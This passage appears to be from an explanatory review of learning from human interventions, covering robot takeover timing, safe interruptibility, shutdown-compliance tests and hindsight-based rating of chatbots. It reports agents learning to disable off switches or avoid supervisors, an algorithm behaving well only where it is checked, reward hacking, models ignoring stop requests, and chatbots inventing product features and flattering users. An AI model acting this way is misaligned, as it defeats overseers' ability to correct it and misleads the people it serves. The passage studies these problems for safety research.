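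Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) also note in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* that the window needs careful tuning, and their method does not use one. While the person is driving, the policy keeps proposing actions that the robot does not carry out. Training gives the person's action a target value of +1 and the rejected proposal a target of −1, and a standard reinforcement learning update then passes these values back to earlier steps. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned a task this way within 15 minutes. However, the method has no information about how late a takeover came.

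Expert Intervention Learning trains a robot to avoid situations that lead a human to take over, so it is unclear whether the robot learns to avoid the error or only to avoid being stopped.

### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues deal with delay by asking the supervisor about it. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, starts from a simple model of when people step in. Each action has a cost c(s, a), which is higher the worse the action. The supervisor adds up the costs over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α:

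c(s, a) summed over steps t − w to t > α.

Suppose a drifting car's actions carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, giving running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. An attentive supervisor with a tolerance of 5 takes over at the third step, while a distracted one with a tolerance of 20 waits until the sixth. A single disastrous action can immediately exceed either tolerance.

Nobody can read these costs directly, so the software has to learn them. After each takeover in the driving experiments, the supervisor said how late it had been on a four-level scale:

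| Level | State of the car at takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | The run will end unless someone acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or it is too late to prevent the run from ending |

The supervisor gives live feedback by taking over, but can also wait until all the driving is finished to add the labels that explain each takeover.

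The software then compares short segments of driving, using the levels as tolerances. If a segment led to a takeover at level 3, its total cost was above 3. If another segment passed without a takeover at level 2, its total cost was at most 2, so the first segment was worse. The method doesn't compare a segment that triggered a takeover at level 1 with one that a level-3 supervisor let pass, because either could be worse. The comparisons train a cost function through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the summed costs of the two segments in place of the scores of two answers.

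These comparisons alone do not determine the costs precisely enough, so the researchers also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. Finally, they train the policy to copy the expert where expert actions exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else, including the period before a late takeover.

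Human supervisors took part in the three driving tests, which were all simulated. In the Highway test, the car had to travel as far as possible along a busy four-lane road. The termination rate is the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Test | Learning from Delayed Interventions | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.34 | 0.85 |
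| Roundabout | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Intersection | 0.40 | 0.45 |

On the Highway test, the new method's car also travelled almost twice as far, at a slightly lower speed. Part of its advantage came from extra recordings of unsupervised driving, in which the software labelled every crash as level 4. Without those recordings, its termination rate was 0.50, which is a fairer figure to compare with 0.85. The supervisors' own delay labels also helped, since the rate rose to 0.58 when the researchers replaced those labels with the delay they had asked for.

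Zhu and colleagues introduced some of the delay in these tests themselves by raising the target tolerance as the policy improved, on the theory that people come to trust a better driver and pay less attention. They also found that supervisors were often late even without instructions to delay. Some failed to react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

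The driving tests compare ways of learning from late takeovers. Zhu and colleagues instead held the learning method constant to measure the effect of the delay itself. They trained human-gated DAgger on three equally sized sets of expert data with different average delays. The task was Humanoid, a standard simulation of a human-shaped robot. The average reward was 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. Early terminations roughly tripled between the low-delay and high-delay sets.

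No person took part in this comparison, because the simulated body is too hard for people to control. A trained policy acted as the expert, and a program triggered takeovers based on the sum of squared differences between the robot's actions and the expert's. This let the researchers control the delay precisely, but it leaves out anything else that changes when a real person waits longer.

Learning from Delayed Interventions raised the reward on high-delay data to 3863, compared with 3344 for human-gated DAgger. This recovered only part of the reward lost to late takeovers, since human-gated DAgger reached 4165 when takeovers were prompt.

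### Spending a fixed budget of expert actions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TimelyDAgger* that taking over as early as possible can be wasteful, even if taking over late is harmful. They gave a robot policy a task it already knew, with a change that affected one stage. In a drawer task, for instance, they changed the position in which the robot had to grasp an object but left the drawer-opening stage the same. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the same policy on the recordings, using the same total number of expert actions for each copy.

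The policy succeeded in 42% of attempts after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on takeovers at step 80. An expert who takes over immediately uses much of the budget on opening the drawer, which the robot can already do.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the robot lacks only the skill needed in steps 81 to 120, and the budget is 3,600 expert actions:

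| Expert takes over | Actions per recording | Recordings | Actions on the missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 18 | 720 (20%) |
| After step 80 | 120 | 30 | 1,200 (33%) |
| After step 110 | 90 | 40 | 400 (11%) |

The last row has the most recordings, but they all miss the first three quarters of the skill. In practice they could be worse, because the expert may first have to undo what the robot did wrong.

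Zhao and colleagues call the percentage in the last column the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio. They first mark the part of a successful reference run that requires the new skill. The ratio is the share of expert actions kept for training that match this part and start from a state close to the reference. Actions that undo a large error count only toward the total, so they lower the ratio.

The ratio tended to be higher for methods that produced better policies. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 and was positive in 14 of 15 combinations of task and model. Each correlation rests on only four methods, so a single one means little. The measure also requires someone to know in advance which skill is missing, so it is more useful for checking a collection method than for deciding when to step in.

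Their full method, TimelyDAgger, handles that decision by letting the robot ask for help. The software monitors signals inside the policy and calls the expert when those signals differ too much from the pattern seen in successful demonstrations. It adjusts the threshold for calling after each takeover. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the software lowers the threshold. If no reversal was needed and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request probably came too early, so the software raises it.

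TimelyDAgger produced the best policy in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the main comparison, it reached 66% on the drawer task with the altered grasp, compared with 42% from complete demonstrations. A fixed takeover at step 80 reached 78%, so the software doesn't reliably find the best moment for a takeover.

Scripted experts supplied all the demonstrations in these simulations. In the "human-gated" comparison, a rule that reacted to failures replaced the human supervisor.

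Zhao and colleagues also tested TimelyDAgger on a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board. They moved the board to two new positions, so the robot mainly needed to learn the final insertion. With the same number of expert actions for each method, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both positions, followed by human-gated DAgger and then complete demonstrations. In the human-gated recordings, the expert often had to realign the connector after a failed attempt, while in the complete demonstrations, much of the expert's action data covered picking up and passing the cable. The results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than a full record of every trial.

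### Early and late on two different clocks

Zhu and colleagues found that prompt takeovers were best, and Zhao and colleagues found that immediate ones did badly. These results are compatible because the two studies measure time from different points. Zhu and colleagues measure delay from the robot's error, while Zhao and colleagues count steps from the start of the task in their drawer experiment. At step 0, the robot has not made an error yet. Step 80 is late in the task, but it can still be early relative to the part the robot cannot do.

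The studies also differ in what happens after the takeover. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the expert hands control back once it is safe, so a prompt correction can be short and use little data. In the drawer experiment, the expert finishes the task, so each step earlier that the expert takes over adds another expert action to the recording. Zhu and colleagues' simulated supervisor also steps in only after errors have accumulated, so their experiment could not show the drawbacks of taking over too soon.

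TimelyDAgger's own results also suggest that taking over late can harm learning. In 12 of the 15 simulated combinations, having the expert wait for a failure before taking over produced a worse policy than having the expert demonstrate the whole task.

Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over from a simulated car, measured the policy's error after 200 steps, and found that an intermediate setting worked best. An expert who took over too readily used many actions and kept the car from reaching the situations it needed to learn about. In the extreme case, the method became behavioural cloning. An expert who hardly ever stepped in provided too few corrections.

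The best time to take over is therefore shortly before the robot reaches something it cannot do, or as soon as possible after it starts to go wrong. If a person takes over too early, the recording contains the needed skill along with things the robot already knows, so collecting more recordings can partly make up for it. A late takeover omits the start of the skill, and more recordings made equally late would omit it too.

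### When people actually step in

Scripted experts follow whatever rule the researchers write, and real supervisors may follow a different one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People took over after a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground. Researchers who simulate supervisors often assume that a person steps in when the robot chooses a sufficiently bad action, but by the researchers' measure in this study, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other moments.

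This supports one part of Zhu and colleagues' model, in which supervisors respond to a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. It also suggests that late takeovers are normal, because a person who waits for progress to stall will usually act some time after the error that caused the stall.

The corrections were worse than people's demonstrations of the complete task, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Using a scripted expert that always acts well therefore probably overstates how much a policy can gain from copying takeovers.

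Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that steps in mostly when progress stalls. They used it to rank six learning methods, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real users. The rule that reacts to single bad actions agreed less well with the real users. The team had tuned their simulated supervisor on human data, but the result still suggests that the choice of takeover rule can change which method appears best.

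One response is to let software decide when the operator takes over and when the robot resumes control. Tang and Zhi (2026) tested this in *AutoIntervene*, using real two-armed robots and human operators. Their software compares the camera images and the robot's next planned movements with a memory of successful runs, and calls the operator when the plan repeatedly fails to match. While the operator works, the policy keeps making plans in the background, and the software returns control once several in a row match again. After retraining, the robots succeeded more often than with manual takeover, and the operators spent less time in control. The software decided both the start and the end of each takeover, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better-timed starts from that of shorter recordings.

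The right moment to intervene also changes as the policy improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene++* that help early in training prevents the robot from repeating the same failure, while too much help later deprives it of practice. Their system learns when to hand control to automated helpers. It also reserves regular periods without this help to check what the robot can do by itself, and lengthens them after several successes in a row. On five real tasks, its average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for a method that relied on a human operator's corrections. The share of human intervention fell from 54.03% to 0.77%.

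## When being stopped becomes part of what is learned

A takeover gives a robot a demonstration to copy, but it also cuts short the robot's own attempt. The training data then show the result of the override instead of where the robot's actions would have led. An agent that learns by trial and error can therefore learn an unintended lesson from live oversight, that some choices tend to end in being stopped. A reviewer who looks at a run after it finishes can give it a bad mark, but the record still shows where the robot's actions led.

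### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1 because that job is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying in. A robot that learns from these results will stay indoors and neglect the more important job, even though the reward was correct and the person had good reason to step in.

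Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, rather than as something that happens in the agent's environment. If π(a|h) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a after history h, the agent actually picks a with probability

θI(h) · π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θI(h)) · π(a|h).

Here I(h), between 0 and 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. π_INT is the policy the agent must follow during an interruption, such as standing still. θ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect.

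A policy is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 during training and the agent's own policy still ends up as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This must hold for any rule that triggers interruptions and any imposed behaviour. The agent may do worse along the way, as long as the gap disappears in the long run.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of Q(s, a), the expected total reward for each action in each situation. After each action, they move the matching entry part of the way towards a target:

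Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action that actually comes next)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot at a depot chooses between two routes. Route B pays 6. Route A leads to a gate, where driving on pays 10 and stopping pays 0, and a supervisor makes the robot stop there on half of its trips. For simplicity, set γ to 1. At the gate, both algorithms learn that driving on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, because a forced stop changes only the entry for stopping. They differ in the value they give to choosing A at the depot:

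| At the gate | Share of trips | Sarsa's target for A | Q-learning's target for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives on | Half | 10 | 10 |
| The supervisor stops it | Half | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 10 |

Sarsa values A at about 5 and switches to B, so the robot also avoids the supervisor. The robot needs no concept of a supervisor to do this. If the supervisor stopped fewer than 40% of the trips, A would average more than 6 and the robot would keep using it. Q-learning values A at 10 and keeps choosing it, although it averages only 5 per trip while the overrides continue.

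Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. The task must have a finite number of situations, and the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation while its policy gradually settles on the highest-valued ones.

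The need to keep exploring restricts the supervisor too. If the supervisor stopped every trip at the gate, the robot would never receive the reward of 10. θ therefore has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly. This means the stop button must sometimes fail during training, which is awkward for a safety device. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, a press fails with probability 1/log t at step t. That is still about 7% at the millionth step, though multiplying by a constant below 1 can make it smaller.

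Standard Sarsa does not meet the definition, but it does after a small change, which is to calculate the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor forced. A robot that would normally drive on at the gate then gets a target of 10 even on a trip that ended in a stop.

Deleting the interrupted trips looks simpler and would also give A a value of 10 here, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing such records is likely to introduce its own bias. If the supervisor stops only the trips that are about to end in a crash, for example, the remaining trips make A look safer than it is. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a related failure in a coding model. When they discarded runs with invalid tool calls, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

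### Four algorithms under the same supervisor

In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the action the policy picks is always the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021) drop this assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in situation s when the agent has policy π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before deciding whether to step in.

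They compared Q-learning, standard Sarsa (which they call Empirical Sarsa), Virtual Sarsa (which is similar to Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa) and an evolution strategy. The evolution strategy tries variations of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

Two of the three tests came from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first steps on a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random and the goal harder to reach.

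Langlois and Everitt designed the third test themselves. The agent chooses to do a task either in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

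| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Simulation or reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Enters reality, tries to exploit the flaw, has to abort |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Would work honestly in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality |

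The off switch and the whisky pose the same problem mathematically, because in both cases something replaces the agent's chosen actions. An algorithm that ignores such replacements leaves the switch alone but also drinks the whisky. Ignoring them is desirable when a supervisor overrides the agent but harmful when the agent damages itself.

In all 100 training runs of the third test, the evolution strategy learned to behave well only where the supervisor checked, which earned it the most reward. Standard Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the current action, so it learned to avoid the supervisor but not to pass the check. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the two algorithms' attempts to exploit the flaw remain obvious.

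Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of its current way of acting, or off-policy, like Q-learning. That explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. The difference depends on what each algorithm optimises. For the two versions of Sarsa, the next action used in the target determines this.

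How the software logs an override can matter just as much. Suppose the log for the gate records the robot's proposed action, "drive on", together with the reward of 0 from the forced stop. The value of driving on then falls to 5, and Q-learning avoids route A as well. Langlois and Everitt point out that logging the proposed action would also teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky.

### Making the takeover a penalty

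Sometimes a developer wants the agent to learn from being stopped. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a human takes over and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to the earlier choices that made the takeover likely. Even a late takeover, which makes a poor demonstration, can therefore teach the agent to avoid the situations that led to it.

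The method depends on when the supervisor steps in. Luo and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with scripted supervisors of different skill levels. One kind stepped in mainly when a separate value estimate rated the supervisor's action clearly above the robot's, and the other stepped in at random. The table shows average scores, where 100 is the level of a reference expert:

| Task | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | Human-gated DAgger |
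|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

In the hopping task, a supervisor who could score only about 15 trained a robot that scored 108. Recognising a mistake can be much easier than correcting it. But these supervisors judged the robot with a value estimate that could be far better than their own skill, and the results got worse as that estimate became less accurate. When a real person supervised, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in every trial after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes in total. It learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

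Penalizing takeovers works well if the supervisor steps in because the agent did something wrong, and if the agent can reduce takeovers only by doing the task better. The warehouse example fails the first condition because the supervisor steps in when it rains, so a penalty would teach the robot to avoid outdoor work that it does well. The off switch example fails the second because an agent can get a perfect score of 0 by disabling the switch. It can also score 0 by doing nothing, unless the supervisor treats idleness as a mistake.

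### Removing the override from the policy update

Many current systems choose actions with a neural network that has a memory, so an override can also affect what they do afterwards. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to avoid other aircraft while supervisors sometimes took control. During an override, the policy kept outputting turns that the drone didn't carry out. The training software left these turns out of the reward-based policy update, but kept the overridden steps for the drone's memory and for estimating values.

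This prevents the policy from getting credit or blame for a supervisor's actions. It doesn't make the policy indifferent to overrides, because the policy still gets credit or blame for the choices that led up to them. In the route example, the value estimate at the gate would be 5 because it would be based on how trips actually ended, so training would still push the policy towards B.

Overrides also made collisions more likely after the drone regained control. Conrad and colleagues traced this partly to the drone's memory, which had developed during manoeuvres its policy had not chosen. They then built networks with a separate input showing when a supervisor had replaced an action. The best design had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than a standard network trained under the same conditions.

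### Language-model agents

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy gradients, which make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. Leike and colleagues classify policy gradients, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be fixed easily. Suppose route A scores 10 on half of its runs and 0 on the other half, which someone stops, while route B scores 6. Route A then averages only 5, so training with a policy gradient shifts the agent towards B.

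Suppose the billing agent from the first section asks permission to weaken the test, the user refuses, and the run ends with a score of 0. Training on that run could make the agent less likely to try to weaken the test. It could also make the agent less likely to ask, if the agent can make the same change through a command that needs no approval. The theory predicts a shift towards whichever alternative scores better.

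There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. A proper test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, refuse permission to only one of them, and compare their behaviour after the refusals ended. The research from 2025 and 2026 instead covers automatic cut-offs during training and stop requests given to models after training.

Cut-offs change what a model learns. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained models on mathematics problems and discarded everything beyond a token limit (a token is a short piece of text), so an unfinished answer scored 0. As they tightened the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens, one small model's average answer shrank from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. The answers stayed short in tests that allowed 32,768 tokens. But the training prompts also stated the limit, so the cut-off may not explain the whole change.

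Discarding the cut-off runs tends to have the opposite effect. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that, with a limit of 20,000 tokens, models trained without those runs tended to write longer answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that discarding them made early training more stable, but that keeping them in the final stage gave shorter answers and better results. For agents that use tools, the developers in *AgentOmnia* (2026) discard cut-off runs that pass basic checks for faults such as repeated tool calls, and penalise the rest. This resembles penalising a takeover only when the agent was at fault.

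A token limit is still a weak stand-in for a human supervisor. It applies at a fixed point, and a model can avoid it by finishing sooner, which is what the developers want. A person's refusal depends on what the agent is doing and what the person notices.

Tests of finished models show how often they fail to stop, but not why. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of coding and command-line tasks and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. On one coding benchmark, failures rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a task to 1.2% for those near the end, where more of the models' explanations mentioned that the work was nearly finished.

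Training on interrupted runs could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary training that rewards finished tasks. A model can also appear to resist because its instructions are unclear. In one widely discussed shutdown test, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt stated that shutting down took priority over the task. The same wording also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, without retraining.

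## Rating an answer before or after its consequences are known

People usually rate a chatbot at the end of the conversation, before the consequences of its answer are known. Someone who asks which laptop to buy can tell at once whether the reply is clear and polite, but can't tell whether the advice was good until they have used the laptop. Their rating is therefore foresight feedback. It relies on a forecast of how the laptop will turn out, which they base largely on what the chatbot has just told them.

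A chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making poor advice sound better. The second is a form of reward hacking. A robot that drops a cup can't similarly change its supervisor's opinion of the result.

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, 2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues propose showing evaluators an answer's consequences before asking them to judge it. A language model simulates the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical.

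### Foresight value and hindsight value

What the chatbot should improve is the user's utility, meaning everything the user gains or loses after the conversation ends at time k:

U = r(k) + γ·r(k+1) + γ²·r(k+2) + … + γᴺ·r(k+N)

Here r(t) is how good things are at time t by the user's own preferences, γ is the usual discount, here below 1, and N is how far ahead the sum looks. When the conversation ends, U depends on two unknowns. One is the state of the world s, such as whether a television really has the feature the user wants. The other is what the user will do, which depends on their state of mind z. If EU(s, z) is the expected utility given both, there are two ways to estimate it:

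foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's own belief, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a separate world model

A world model is a program that predicts how things turn out. The user's state of mind, z, appears in both formulas because the conversation is supposed to affect what the user does. In the foresight value, however, z also determines what the user believes about the world. Liang and colleagues identify this as the problem, because the chatbot's words shape the beliefs the user relies on to judge those words.

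Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in the shop doesn't have it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a chatbot admits that the television is unsuitable, the customer leaves. If it falsely claims that the television has 8K resolution, the customer is 90% sure the claim is true and buys it.

| Chatbot's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value, perfect simulator | Hindsight value, simulator wrong 30% of the time |
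|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The false claim | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Even the unreliable simulator favours the true claim. Accuracy still matters, because a simulator that was wrong more than half the time would favour the false one. But during training, the chatbot can raise the customer's confidence from 90% to 99% by sounding more certain, while its wording has no effect on the simulator's 30% error rate.

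This holds only if the simulator is never given the chatbot's claims, since they might mislead it as well. It needs as input what the customer decided to buy and what the product is really like. Even then, the chatbot could learn to recommend products the simulator overrates, so a systematic error in the simulator can still do harm.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight gets closer to the ideal judgement as evaluators see further ahead. Ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

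γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ).

A short look ahead is enough only when distant consequences matter little. If γ is 0.9 and r lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 10. Stopping after 10 steps leaves an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 leaves up to 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100, and the error after 50 steps can still be about 60.

### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. Every scenario had three options, each with a cost and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some entries in the chatbot's list read "not specified", which gave it a chance to guess.

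The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the consequences. As the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy and rated one shop above the other, either immediately or after seeing the simulated result. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training, and no person labelled any of them.

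The researchers then measured the customer's satisfaction and the true utility of the decision. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $950 when the cheapest suitable product cost $770 would give a true utility of 0.81.

With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. These are the final figures for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, where both measures run from −1 to 1:

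| Judgements used for training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row supports the argument about imperfect simulators. The small model predicted consequences less accurately, but training still produced a chatbot that helped its customers on average. Immediate judgements also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

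The chatbot trained on immediate judgements had learned to make things up. In one conversation it assured a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight replied that none of the options had it. The habit also carried over to subjects other than shopping, which was the topic of all the training conversations. On one question-answering test for invented facts, Llama-3-8B was right 41% of the time before this training, 38% after training on immediate judgements and 52% after training with hindsight.

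This is close to a clean test of one of the five meanings of timing, because the same evaluator judged the same kind of conversation and only its knowledge of the consequences changed. The evaluator was a language model, so Liang and colleagues checked whether it judged as people do by giving ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This suggests that the model judges much as typical customers do, though a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

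### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots with 200 participants recruited online, giving each one a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate judgements (RLHF), and half used one trained with hindsight (RLHS). Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

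| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, so an evaluator comparing them at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to choose the one that served customers better. For the RLHF chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Its average utility was below zero, so its customers would have been better off, on average, leaving without buying anything.

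The task suited hindsight unusually well because the requirement was a single checkable fact, the answer came within minutes, and participants had no money at stake. The chatbots they rated had already finished training, so the study shows that people's ratings change when they learn the consequences, but not what a chatbot would learn from those ratings.

### Ratings from real conversations

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, with more complications. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not their own or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that they are being persecuted, declaring the user's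 partner "toxic", or writing a complete message for the user to send to a former partner. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, the most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say it didn't sound like them.

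Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, and gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Anthropic summarises about 50 such cases, in which the consequences included financial losses and damaged relationships. Most of these users kept their beliefs and did not see the consequences as evidence against the advice.

The contrast between the two sets of ratings is weaker evidence than it appears. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than asking the same people to rate the same advice twice. They used a language model to identify the cases in which users had acted, and the signs it used often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those cases are partly due to how the researchers found them. Someone who sent the message and was pleased with the reply might never have mentioned it. Users who rate responses may also differ from those who don't.

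Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass on the apparent preference for disempowering answers in users' raw ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers was almost the same as with random picks. The reward model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did little to favor or penalize disempowering ones.

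In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same people rate chatbot conversations twice. Eight participants installed a browser extension that prompted them for a rating after certain conversations. When a related email appeared later, the extension showed the conversation again and prompted them for a new rating. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 of them. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

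Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). With eight participants, that could be chance. Most of them were students, and most of the conversations were about homework. A related email also doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that participants changed their minds for several reasons, including trying out the answer, checking it elsewhere and thinking about it again. Some of the later ratings may therefore still have been foresight feedback.

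### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Immediate ratings probably helped make a version of ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The version was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

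OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

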